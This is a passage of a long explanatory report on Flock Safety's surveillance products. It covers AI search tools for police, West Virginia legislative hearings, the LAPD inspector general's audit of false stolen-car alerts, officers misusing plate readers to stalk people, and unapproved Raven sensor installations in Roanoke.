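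Flock has long told the public that its license plate cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals". The claim covers only those cameras, and the company now offers or is testing several other products that do some of these things.

The simplest AI search tool is FreeForm, which lets an officer describe what to look for in ordinary words and returns matching images. Police have run at least hundreds of FreeForm searches for people, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, including "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard". Some of the searches mentioned a person's race or signs of their politics. A hat and a tattoo can be enough to pick someone out on a quiet street, so the software can be useful without recognizing faces. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* notes that Flock advertises searches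 such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as a way to find suspects and missing people.

Officers also search for conduct that may not be a crime. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 log entries in which police used "loitering" labels to pull up footage of people in cars and on foot.

Nova links the plate scans to public records, material from the open internet and the department's dispatch data. An officer can use its single search bar to go from a plate to a person and what the authorities know about them. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* revealed the product in May 2025, when selected police departments were already using it and Flock planned a general release that June. The company had also considered adding personal data that hackers had stolen from other businesses. It dropped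 that idea after the report but still markets the rest of Nova, which SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* describes as a search engine for police.

Flock defends Nova by saying that officers can often get the same information elsewhere, and that putting it in one place makes their use of it easier to oversee. It also said that Nova had already helped a detective confirm suspects in a child exploitation case. Both points have some force, but gathering the records in one place also makes them quicker to misuse and gives a private company more of them. The ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026) points out that police investigate many people they never charge, and in doing so store sensitive details about those people's relatives, neighbors and coworkers. Hunyar's question about a gymnastics camera also applies to such files if a vendor's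 software holds them.

OS Investigate, first called Nightshift, goes furthest. In August 2026 the magazine Wired reconstructed the tool from code it had found on Flock's website. Police can start a search with a plate, but 14 of the prompts Wired examined require no plate, name or physical description, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. The officer describes a place, a time and a kind of movement, and the tool returns a list of matching vehicles or people. For any plate on the list, it can add a name and address, contact details, online accounts and relatives. With one of the prompts, the tool is told to find people with at least three arrests within two years, map where they live and run a full background report on three of them.

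The tool comes with 69 prewritten prompts, which officers can edit, according to Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. One is for finding "witnesses based on vehicles most seen in" a neighborhood at a certain time of day over the last 14 days. Officers have to give a reason for the search, but the form doesn't appear to require any particular detail or length.

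Another prompt searches for vehicles that visited three or more shops within three days, which a detective might use to look for a shoplifting crew. Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that the cameras near a town's shops scan 20,000 different cars in those three days and one in 20 fits the pattern. The search would return 1,000 cars. If the crew drives two of them, the other 998 belong to people running errands such as buying groceries or returning shoes, and a car picked at random from the list has a 0.2 percent chance of being the crew's.

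The cameras read the 998 plates correctly, so better cameras would not fix this. Those drivers did what the detective asked about, as many other people do in any ordinary week. The true list might be even longer, since a plate reader records a car on a road and does not show whether the driver went into a store or only passed by. The tool also filters out buses, semi-trucks and company vans, which leaves mostly private drivers.

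The detective could cut the list to a handful by keeping only the cars that were near each store when somebody stole from it. That would be ordinary police work, and a computer would do it well. But that search starts from known thefts, and OS Investigate does not require officers to start from a known crime. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, told Wired that officers could use the tool to go fishing for crimes, and that asking it to "find me criminal patterns" will get a different answer from asking whether there are any. A year earlier, Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objected to Flock's first tools for flagging suspicious movements, arguing that software was now generating the suspicion.

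Flock did not dispute the features Wired described. It said that OS Investigate is separate from its license plate product, that a small group of police agencies is testing it, and that its capabilities may change before a wider release. The interface also warns officers about possible mistakes, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. The warning helps only if officers treat the results as leads, and the names and home addresses probably make those results look much more certain than they are.

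### Questions in West Virginia

Flock has only about ten customers in West Virginia, but lawmakers there have questioned the company more persistently than most. On August 9, 2026, Kevin Kane, Flock's director of government affairs, appeared before a joint committee of the legislature. Members of both parties raised concerns (Douglas and Schulz, *Lawmakers Appear Skeptical In Surveillance Camera Discussion*), and lawmakers spent more than an hour trying to find out how the system works. The headline on Coyne's report (2026) described them as "not too reassured".

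Delegate Tristan Leavitt, a Republican, later recalled that Flock had denied at the hearing that it had ever been hacked, according to Bishop's *Facing mounting criticism, Flock plans steps to answer concerns over cameras*. The denial may be defensible in a narrow sense, because nobody had to break a password to watch the open Condor feeds, and the stolen logins belonged to Flock's customers. But a legislator who wanted to know whether strangers had been able to see through the cameras would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

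Lawmakers then sent written questions about security, accuracy and data sharing. *Flock Safety faces scrutiny from lawmakers over dodged questions* (Culvyhouse, 2026) reports that Flock avoided answering most of them. In October, four Republican members of the House committee wrote to Haley to call the company back.

Haley appeared by video on November 9 with Flock's director of product security and privacy, and said he was there to "clarify the record where we can". He acknowledged that several lawmakers had found some of his colleague's answers unsatisfactory. He said he was confident that the colleague had been honest, and that he was "puzzled, frankly, by the tone" of the exchanges since (McElhinny, 2026, *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again*). Leavitt answered that Haley's opening statement had skipped the questions in the lawmakers' last letter, and went through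 them one by one. Much of the hour-and-a-half session was about where the images go and who can see them.

The committee is working on statewide rules for the cameras. Delegate Kayla Young, a Democrat, asked how many customers Flock had in the state. Haley first said "a relatively small number", then that he did not know, and finally that it was around 10 or 11. He could not say how many cameras those customers had, but offered to find out.

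## Los Angeles: cars wrongly flagged as stolen

The arguments in Mountain View and Dunwoody were mostly about who could see the cameras' data, but in Los Angeles people also began to ask how often alerts were wrong. On July 10, 2026, the city's police inspector general, Matthew Barragan, sent a 98-page audit, *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), to the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). It found that in two months officers had received 161 alerts for cars that turned out not to be stolen. On July 11, the LAPD announced that it was not renewing its agreement with Flock, and news reports soon linked that decision to the audit.

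All the alerts whose outcomes Barragan counted, including these 161, came from Axon's plate readers, not Flock's. Axon's readers are part of the video system inside about 1,500 patrol cars. The LAPD also had 138 Flock cameras on poles, all on the west side of the city, and Motorola cameras on 160 poles and the roofs of 140 patrol cars. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* nevertheless describes the 161 as cars that Flock had flagged by mistake. The headline of 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* also goes beyond the audit, because Barragan did not count how many of the 161 drivers were pulled over. Some may never have known that an officer had checked on their car.

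### What the inspector general counted

Barragan's staff examined August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made about 210 million scans. They could trace outcomes only for Axon's in-car cameras, because Axon's software lets officers record what they did about an alert and the software for the roof cameras does not. Axon's cameras sent officers about 50,000 alerts for 5,911 different plates. Many alerts were repeats, since every patrol car that arrives at a scene can get its own alert for the same plate.

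For 4,575 of these, officers had chosen "no action taken" or nothing, which the software stores the same way. Some were probably on another call or could not safely turn around. For 1,182, the recorded action did not match what had happened, which can happen when officers from several cars each make an entry. The staff also found 337 recoveries of stolen cars and 68 stops that led to 74 arrests, which they checked against body camera video. These categories add up to more than 5,911, so they must overlap. The inspector general warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

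In the 161 mistaken cases, the cameras read the plates correctly and officers confirmed the match, but further investigation showed that the car was not stolen. Barragan's main explanation is slow record-keeping, which can leave a plate on a hot list after police have recovered the car. Officers got about one mistaken alert for every two stolen cars they recovered. This comparison is more useful than the mistaken cases' small share of the 5,911 plates, because officers recorded no outcome for most of those plates. The true number of mistaken alerts was probably higher, because an officer who ignores an alert never learns whether it was right.

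These mistakes are dangerous because of how police stop stolen cars. An alert does not immediately show LAPD officers why a plate is on the list, so they have to look that up on the patrol car's computer. In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, officers used what the department calls high-risk tactics. They typically call for backup and a helicopter, draw their guns and order everyone out of the car. A driver who recently got a stolen car back could face the same treatment.

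### How an alert goes wrong

The best-known cause is a misread character. Dirt or a plate holder can cause misreadings, and the software often confuses similar characters such as 0 and O, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute is a libertarian law firm that represents residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over their cameras.

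The software can also read every character correctly but get the state wrong. Two states can issue the same number, so a stolen car from Nevada may share its number with a California car that hasn't been reported stolen. In Sedgwick County, Kansas, in 2023, a Flock camera similarly failed to tell a temporary plate from a permanent one, and deputies detained an innocent couple at gunpoint.

A hot list goes out of date when police recover a stolen car and nobody removes its plate from the list. A stolen car's plate stays in California's statewide database until the agency that entered it removes it, and the LAPD can remove only its own entries. Entries in the county sheriff's separate database don't expire automatically, while those that LAPD officers make by hand expire after three days. In 2018, police in Hercules, California, held a driver and the driver's brother at gunpoint because their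 rental car had been stolen and officers had not updated the list after the car was recovered.

Officers sometimes put the wrong plate on a list. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the Institute for Justice recorded three drivers in Colorado whom police pulled over repeatedly because of this mistake. The cameras were reading their plates correctly, so every camera they passed could lead to another stop.

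Police sometimes know only part of a plate, so they want the system to alert them even to partial matches, which causes some false alerts. Officers are supposed to compare the two plates themselves after an alert. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes this explanation for why the system treated the plate 34 10 DTM as a match for 34 DTM.

The institute attributed about a third of the 27 wrongful stops it first collected to machine errors, and the rest to people who entered the data wrongly or misinterpreted it. Its list has since grown to 37 incidents, most of them found in news reports and court records, so it probably overrepresents dramatic cases and misses many short, polite stops. Oak Park, Illinois, was the only place the institute found that regularly published such errors. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of bad data in at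 least a third of the stops that followed a Flock alert.

### Roseville's misreads

In Roseville, near Sacramento, most of the errors came from the cameras. The Roseville Police Department examined 1,427 Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. It reports that 1,011 of the alerts, or 71 percent, were misreads, and that none of these led to a stop or an arrest. The cameras also failed to alert police to some wanted cars, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

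Flock told Business Insider, which had obtained the records, that Roseville used older hardware and had placed its cameras higher and farther from traffic than the company usually recommends. Flock also said the cameras' performance had improved significantly, but the police disputed this, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*. Flock's explanation is plausible, since the software has fewer pixels to read when a plate is farther away. But Flock normally maintains the cameras it leases, so it had some responsibility for fixing them. Carscoops (2026) reports that internal emails show Flock's engineers worked on the errors, and that the police have kept the system because it helps them solve crimes.

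The 71 percent is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras scanned. Flock's accuracy claims, which Jalopnik says have ranged from 93 to 99 percent, are about scans. A camera can read nearly every plate correctly and still produce mostly false alerts, because so few of the cars it scans are wanted.

In a hypothetical city, cameras make 1,000,000 scans, 100 of them of wanted cars, and the software correctly flags 95 of those. If it also misreads one in 10,000 of the other 999,900 scans as a plate on the hot list, it produces about 100 false alerts. The police then get about 195 alerts, just under half of which are correct.

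This city would match Roseville's result if the software misread only about one scan in 4,300, or 0.02 percent, as a wanted plate. The share of false alerts depends just as much on the number of wanted cars. If only 10 of the million scans were of wanted cars and the software still made 100 false matches, fewer than one alert in ten would be right. A quiet suburb should therefore expect a larger share of false alerts than a city with many car thefts, even if both use the same cameras and hot list. A longer list also makes a misread more likely to match an entry. The example leaves out old and mistaken entries, which would add false alerts even if the cameras read every plate correctly.

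### What a check would have changed

Roseville avoided wrongful stops because its staff check each alert several times. A dispatcher compares the camera's photograph with the plate on the hot list to catch misreads, then asks the agency that entered the plate whether the entry is still current. Officers who find the car must read the plate themselves and confirm it with the dispatcher before they stop anyone. A thief may get away during these checks.

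In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 as a 2 on the plate of a red Dodge Ram driven by Brandon Upchurch and sent police a stolen-vehicle alert. Officers detained him at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. According to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*, he later received a $35,000 settlement. If the officers had compared the truck's plate with the one on the hot list before drawing their guns, they would have had no reason to stop him.

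Police in Sherwood, Arkansas, made a similar mistake in February 2026, after a Flock camera misread a digit on the license plate of a couple's SUV. Officers ordered the couple out at gunpoint and handcuffed them while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back. The officers realized their error several minutes later, though they could have caught it by reading the plate from behind the SUV before anyone got out. As they removed the handcuffs, one officer said he was not going to call the cameras "completely perfect".

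In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they relied on Flock's matching by make, model and color. It led them to a different red Alfa Romeo, which belonged to a friend of Hugo Parra's, and they arrested all three people in it, including Parra. Reading the plate again would not have helped him, since police had no number to compare it with. He spent nearly a month in jail.

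The camera scanned the friend's car five miles from the crime scene, 23 seconds after the real suspect fled, according to Landes in *When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury*. To get there from the scene in that time, the car would have had to average about 780 miles an hour. The scan's time and location were evidence of Parra's innocence, and police could have checked them against the time of the crime before making an arrest.

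### The dispute over who owns the data

The main reason the LAPD gave for letting its Flock agreement lapse was control over data, not false alerts. Its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said the sticking point was "very clear terms about who owns the data" and about what happens to it after Flock collects it. The inspector general found that under the three-year agreement, signed on June 11, 2023, Flock kept the right to any recordings or data and could use the data for any purpose.

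A second agreement, from January 2025, covered 50 cameras that Flock lent the city after the Palisades fire. It made the LAPD the "sole and exclusive owner" of their data, although Flock could still strip out identifying details and use the rest to improve its products. It had no provisions for a data breach caused by Flock, and the space for the city attorney's signature was blank. Since Flock had already accepted city ownership of the data in one neighborhood, the two sides should be able to agree on it for the whole city. They will probably find it harder to agree on what Flock may do with data it does not own and what it must pay if it breaks the rules. Fajardo (2026) reports in *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements* that the LAPD wanted civil penalties if Flock shared data with outside agencies.

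Barragan also found a gap in how Axon's data is protected. Axon's own software cannot search scans by plate number, so LAPD officers search them through Flock's. The LAPD owns those scans under the city's contract with Axon, but nobody could show Barragan a written agreement on how Flock must protect them, and he could not determine what access Flock had. In 2020, California's state auditor had told the department to put better data safeguards in its plate reader contracts.

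The department tried to replace its Flock agreement before it expired. In April 2026, Commander Randy Goddard told the police commission that the city attorney's office was drafting a $1 contract with Flock, Knock LA reported. A City Council motion filed on May 29 called for the commission to make no new agreements with the company (Los Angeles City Council, 2026). The old agreement expired in June, and the department lost access to Flock's camera data, according to Fortune (2026).

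Flock called the LAPD's decision not to renew its contract a "disappointing pause" and complained of "misconceptions" about the company, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026). Some of Flock's critics were disappointed too, because they had first taken the announcement for a break with the company. The office of Los Angeles Council District 13 told residents that the LAPD "isn't walking away from Flock" and was negotiating a new contract. The nonrenewal was mostly meant to get better terms. Police Chief Jim McDonnell continued to praise plate readers as a very valuable investigative tool.

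### A commission vote on every contract

MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) reports that the police commission adopted all three of Barragan's recommendations on July 14. The first suspended new cameras and new contracts until the city had gathered public input and reassessed its suppliers and their handling of data. After that, the commission must approve every agreement with a plate reader company, even a free one. A similar rule in Phoenix would have required a public vote on the free agreement that gave its police access to Flock's network.

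The second recommendation is to audit officers' use of the data every year and warn them clearly that misuse can lead to discipline. The department's policy already called for periodic audits, but its audit division had issued only one report, in 2022. The third is to adopt a standard way of recording stops that begin with an alert, so that a future inspector general can count wrongful stops more reliably than Barragan could.

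Barragan's office took comments at an online meeting on July 30 and in writing until August 6, according to its notice for the *Public Listening Session* (2026). MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026) reports that on September 22 the commission approved a free three-month pilot program with Axon that would put 30 plate readers on streetlights. McDonnell issued new plate reader guidelines on October 16. Four days later, Goddard told a council committee that an alert is not probable cause and that officers must verify both the plate and its status through an independent source. The policy that Barragan had reviewed required officers only to "attempt to verify" an alert before a stop.

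Council member Hugo Soto-Martinez tried to send the pilot back to the commission. He wanted an independent audit of past data use, commission oversight of data sharing, and tighter limits on how many LAPD employees could use the system. On October 27 the council voted 9 to 6 for his motion, which needed 10 votes, so the pilot could go ahead in the west San Fernando Valley. Bob Blumenfield, who represents the area, said residents had been asking for the cameras because neighboring districts had them. His colleague Eunisses Hernandez objected that council members were condemning federal immigration policy while expanding surveillance that could put immigrant families at risk, according to MyNewsLA's *Divided LA Council Moves Ahead with ALPR Pilot Program* (2026).

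Opposition now extends to plate readers from any company. In November, District 13 declined a donation of plate readers planned for Western Avenue and began considering cameras that don't read plates, according to LAist's *LAPD’s plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock* (2026). The LAPD is also seeking a 10-year technology contract with Axon, according to *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026). Axon's cameras produced all 161 mistaken alerts in the audit and will keep producing them if the hot lists stay out of date. An LAPD spokesperson told The Record in early September that the department and Flock were still negotiating a deal.

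## Braselton, Georgia: police who tracked people they knew

On November 19, 2025, state agents arrested Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, a town of 17,000 people about 45 miles northeast of Atlanta. He had announced his resignation the same day, according to AP's *Georgia police chief charged with using license plate readers to stalk* (2025). The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Braselton Police Chief for Harassment and Stalking* (2025) lists the charges as stalking, harassing communications, violating his oath, and several counts of misusing license plate readers. Its agents concluded that he used the readers "to harass and stalk multiple individuals". The cameras read the plates correctly, and the danger came from the man running the searches rather than from wrong entries on hot lists, as it had in Los Angeles.

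One of them was Marci Bakely, an Air Force veteran and Steffman's former girlfriend. The Washington Post reported her case in an August 2026 investigation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). The couple broke up in late 2023, but Steffman kept texting her about where she had been. Bakely put up cameras around her house and had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. When she pressed him in July 2024, he told her he had used a "Flock camera" and promised not to "ever look again".

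Bakely believed him. Months later she heard on the local news about Have I Been Flocked, the campaign site that collects police search logs, and entered her plate number. The logs contained roughly 600 searches for her car and her teenage daughter's. Steffman had searched for Bakely's car over about 13 months, sometimes dozens of times a week and often between midnight and 4 a.m. The searches ended in August 2025, so most of them probably came after his promise.

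That month she asked a court for a protective order. In her petition she accused Steffman of tracking her with plate readers, following her and sending her maps of her whereabouts, according to the North Gwinnett Voice. The judge called his conduct "concerning" but denied the order because she had no evidence that the stalking was still going on. He suggested she go to the county sheriff, whose office passed the case to the state bureau. After working with Flock, agents gathered enough evidence to charge Steffman, WSB-TV reported.

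Steffman died at his home in April 2026, before any court had ruled on the charges, in what officials called a suicide. He was free on bonds of $13,000, according to WGTJ. In August the town fired a second officer, who had misused the system in 2024 and 2025, according to the Gainesville Times' *Braselton officer fired after investigation finds Flock misuse* (2026). That period overlaps with Steffman's searches, so the chief responsible for supervising the officer was apparently misusing the system during part of the same time. Braselton approved a new permanent chief, Michael Wilkie, in November.

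### What a search log can catch

The system runs a search whether or not the officer's stated reason makes sense, and the entry sits in the search log until somebody reads it. As in Mountain View, one search can appear in many agencies' logs. Lookout reported that opponents of the cameras in Santa Cruz County, California, found searches by Steffman in data from the small city of Capitola. Nobody in Capitola could have told from the log entries whether the Georgia police chief was working on a case.

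The reasons officers enter for their searches are often useless. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, the Institute for Justice found that the three most common entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). In Joplin, Missouri, a local group that obtained the police logs found that 85 percent of searches had one-word reasons and fewer than 3 percent were linked to a criminal case.

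Misuse is harder to catch when officers enter plausible false reasons for their searches than when they enter nonsense. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, an officer searched for her ex-girlfriend's plate more than 650 times, then for the new partner's plate more than 200 times under the label "traffic infraction", according to internal affairs reports described by The New Bedford Light. A colleague looked up his girlfriend's plate nearly 70 times, for reasons that included "hit and run". A supervisor reading one of these entries alone would have seen an ordinary search, because the pattern appears only when someone groups the log by officer and plate.

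Laurie Moore's case in Albany County, New York, is a good test of these safeguards, because the sheriff's office had a rule, a log and a reason field. Moore, a senior investigator with 13 years at the office, allegedly searched for her ex-girlfriend's plate almost 3,000 times in a little over a year, an average of up to eight times a day. Searches for four other people she knew brought the total to more than 4,000, according to WSHU's *Albany County Sheriff's investigator searched Flock cameras for ex's car 3,000 times* (2026). The county had only 32 Flock cameras. A list of the plates its staff searched most often would almost certainly have had the ex-girlfriend's at or near the top.

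The office began to investigate only after an outsider sent in a tip on September 4, 2026. Sheriff Craig Apple said that staff had to enter a case number and a reason, and that the reasons Moore entered "were not true", according to ABC News' *Albany investigator arrested for allegedly using Flock camera to track ex-girlfriend* (2026). Within days, the office had audited its entire staff, arrested Moore using records it already had, and suspended a member of its command staff.

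Moore faces two misdemeanor charges, official misconduct and falsifying business records, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The second charge probably rests on the false reasons she entered for her searches, so those entries may help convict her, although having to give a reason did not stop her. Apple still calls the cameras "a necessary tool". He has ordered monthly audits and now requires a supervisor to approve searches, which is the bigger change because a second person must review each search before it runs.

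### What Audit Assistance flags

In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, a tool that groups an agency's searches, which busy supervisors tend not to do themselves. It looks for signs of possible misuse, such as repeated searches for one plate, bursts of searches in the middle of the night and searches by off-duty officers, and notifies supervisors inside Flock's software. Flock says it will not disclose the exact criteria because officers could use them to avoid detection.

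Steffman's searches closely fit the first two signs, but they ended eight months before the tool existed. Once it was available, most agencies left it off. Flock told the Post in early August that roughly one in four had turned it on. When the company announced on August 13 that it would make the reviews mandatory, it put the share at about a third of 7,000 agencies, according to a second Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Langley said he had expected more local officials to turn on the safeguards themselves.

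Flock credits the tool with flagging misconduct by five officers in Albany, Georgia, whom the city fired in July. In Shively, Kentucky, it flagged an officer, Asad Zahir, whom authorities accuse of searching for two vehicles registered to his ex-girlfriend. He ran 2,048 searches between January and May, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Kentucky Officer Accused of Misusing Flock Cameras 2,000 Times* (2026). That is about 13 a day, so he had learned a great deal about her movements before anyone acted on the warning.

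Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project, a research center on police accountability, recommends "a healthy dose of skepticism" until there is evidence that the tool works as Flock describes. The two successes don't show how reliable it is, because the numbers of missed cases and false alarms are unknown. In Albany County, Moore's searches went on for more than a year. Either the tool was not running, it missed the searches, or nobody acted on its warnings.

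The usefulness of its warnings also depends on who receives them. In some towns the police chief administers the Flock account, so a warning about the chief may go to the chief. Tehrangi Chapman, an internal affairs detective in Milwaukee, had been investigating another officer for misusing Flock. A separate inquiry found that Chapman had misused it himself, and prosecutors charged him with misconduct. The name in the log can also be wrong, because an officer can use someone else's login. An officer in Indianapolis allegedly used a colleague's account to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times.

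### DeKalb County and Atlanta check their officers

Several Georgia departments reviewed their logs in the summer of 2026. On July 17 the DeKalb County sheriff's office arrested one of its sergeants, Kabiru Salawu, after an internal investigation, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *DeKalb deputy arrested for misuse of Flock tech* (2026). Salawu had worked there since 2009. The office also fired him, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb deputy fired, charged with misusing Flock cameras* (2026).

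The county's police department, which is separate from the sheriff's office, suspended eight employees after what it called a routine audit. It had not fired or charged any of them by August 10, and it did not say what they had done, according to 95.5 WSB's *8 DeKalb police employees suspended over misuse of Flock Safety system* (2026). The Institute for Justice lists five of the eight as having searched without a legitimate police purpose. The different outcomes may reflect different conduct, but the department has disclosed too little for residents to judge whether the suspensions were lenient.

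That month Atlanta's mayor, Andre Dickens, ordered a "comprehensive review" of the city's Flock system, and the police formed a team to look for unauthorized searches (Abusaid, *Amid growing scrutiny, Atlanta police look to root out Flock misuse*, 2026). The team audited 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged about 79 of them, or 0.07 percent, for further review (Abusaid, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, 2026). An audit in Savannah found that 127 of roughly 39,000 searches were inappropriate, including some for relatives and acquaintances (Atlanta Black Star, 2026). That rate is almost five times the share flagged in Atlanta.

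Neither percentage is a good measure of harm, because an officer can follow someone's movements with a few dozen searches. Atlanta's figure could also be too high if the flagged searches turn out to be legitimate, or too low if officers typed convincing reasons for improper ones. It still suggests that most officers use the system for work, as Flock and the police have always said.

Dickens responded in September with plans for legislation to set citywide rules for plate readers and other police cameras, according to Lupiani's *Atlanta proposes new rules for Flock cameras, public safety tech* (2026). By November 18 the police had revised their own policy, begun monthly audits, retrained officers and tightened access. They expected to finish investigating the flagged searches within 60 days, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy*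 (2026).

### Counting the officers

The Post reviewed thousands of pages of police and court records and interviewed seven alleged victims for its August 4 investigation. It found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers, charged with doing so or, in some cases, convicted. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman the officer wanted to meet. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock, and the rest its competitors. By August 13, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen other cases.

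The Institute for Justice began publishing a database on August 12 with more than 140 examples, according to its announcement, *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). The database had 197 entries by early September and later reached 279. These figures are not comparable with the Post's, because the institute also counts misreads, wrongful stops and improper data sharing, and gives each officer in a group a separate entry, so the eight DeKalb suspensions count as eight. The two counts are also not independent, because the Post drew some of its cases from the institute's earlier work and both rely heavily on local news reports.

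David Ulevitch, a partner at Flock's investor Andreessen Horowitz, called the cases "an infinitesimally small number" and "truly a nonissue". Flock has 140,000 active users, so the Post's 50 officers would be about one in 2,800. But the Post's count includes only officers who were caught, and it was soon out of date. By November 16, WSB-TV had reported on at least 40 officers in Georgia alone who had been arrested or were under investigation, according to its story *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (2026).

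*Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in the institute's database in late August. Georgia's police may be no worse than others. The state is one of at least eight where misusing a plate reader is a crime, and several of its departments had just audited their officers. Departments that don't check their logs will usually have no cases to report.

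The way the known cases came to light is the main reason to think the counts are too low. Victims, not Flock or the police, uncovered most of the first 14 stalking cases that the institute collected, Futurism reported. Reporters found others. The sheriff in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, fired a deputy who had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, but only after a journalist asked about it. An officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times over 22 months, and an indictment in Lufkin, Texas, alleges more than 10,000 searches. If searches this frequent can go unnoticed for so long, an officer who looks up an ex twice a month is unlikely to be counted.

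Some victims who do find out have trouble getting help. Alexandria Griffith of Leechburg, Pennsylvania, said the police and the district attorney's office dismissed her repeated warnings about her husband, an officer who had sent her a screenshot from a plate reader made by one of Flock's competitors. Days later, according to a police report, he confronted her with a gun at her parents' home. He disputed the report but pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression.

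Some accusations are wrong, which inflates counts of misuse. In November a metro Atlanta sergeant returned to work after investigators concluded that he had not misused the cameras, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta cop didn’t misuse Flock cameras* (2026). The accuser, his partner's ex, had been arrested for drunk driving and claimed that the sergeant had used the data to catch him. The search log can also help clear an officer in such a case.

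### What the public can check

Flock offers police departments an optional public web page called a transparency portal. A typical page gives the number of vehicles recorded and searches run in the past 30 days, and the number of hot list matches. Inside Investigator found that many Connecticut towns don't publish one, and some of those that do leave out how many cameras they have or which agencies can search them. A Flock representative told a Rhode Island town council that the company's product was the country's "most transparent law enforcement tool". The ACLU of Rhode Island disagreed, partly because the pages are hard to find.

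Even a complete page would not have helped Bakely, because it gives only totals, and 600 searches for one family look the same as 600 searches for stolen cars. She needed the log, which she could read only because someone had obtained a copy through a records request. Have I Been Flocked says that Flock's logs often shorten officers' names, as in "K. Zac", and that it works out the full names from other public records. It has only the logs that agencies release, so a driver who finds nothing there cannot conclude that nobody searched.

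Flock says its logs make misuse provable. "It’s that Flock actually found cops that abused their power," Langley told the Post, "and I want to find all of them." He has a point, since police misused databases for personal reasons long before Flock existed. The Associated Press found hundreds of such cases a decade ago (The Marshall Project, 2026). Flock keeps a dated entry for every search, while an officer who follows someone in an unmarked car may leave no record. Without those entries, Bakely's complaint might have rested on her word against a police chief's.

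The argument is weaker as a defense of how Flock ran the system before August 2026. The network that recorded Steffman's searches also let him follow Bakely from his desk, and the record did not help her until she learned it existed. A later prosecution also does not undo the harm of feeling watched. Eva Galperin, the EFF's director of cybersecurity, points out that an abuser doesn't have to watch all the time, because the victim only has to believe that he could be watching at any moment.

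A log also proves that a search took place but not why. In Jerome County, Idaho, a prosecutor complained to the state attorney general about Sheriff George Oppedyk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that over the following weeks Oppedyk looked up his wife's car several times a day. Oppedyk said he was checking "the system’s reliability". The attorney general, Raúl Labrador, decided he could not prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and said that misusing a plate reader is not in itself a crime in Idaho. Oppedyk resigned without facing charges, and Labrador is working with legislators to change the law.

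## Roanoke, Virginia: audio sensors in unapproved places

In April 2026 the city council of Roanoke, Virginia, approved 75 of Flock's Raven gunshot sensors, along with a list of locations. No installation was due before July. In June a homeowner whose address was not on the list found an unfamiliar device in her yard. Nobody had told her it was coming. A police officer inspected it and identified it as a Raven, the television station WSLS reported.

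The sensor was later removed from her property. The city determined that installers had by then put up 41 Ravens, 30 of them in places the council had not approved. Misread addresses are unlikely to explain errors at nearly three quarters of the sites. The installers were more likely working from a different set of locations than the council's, though this is a guess.

Other governments have found Flock equipment installed on their streets without a proper vote. In Knox County, Tennessee, officials bought plate readers in batches of $24,990, just under the $25,000 at which the mayor's office usually gets involved. The county later asked Flock to remove the cameras, and Flock replied that governments should follow their own purchasing rules. That reply would not apply to Roanoke, where the council had voted and chosen the sites.

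The choice of site also matters more for a microphone than for a plate reader pointed at a road, because a microphone picks up sound from every direction, including the porch behind it. The Roanoke homeowner wondered "who's listening", according to a headline in Straight Arrow News. Police in Lafayette, Louisiana, tested Ravens in high-crime neighborhoods, which put the people who lived there within range. A list of addresses lets residents find out before the vote whether they will be within range of a sensor.

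### From a bang to an alert

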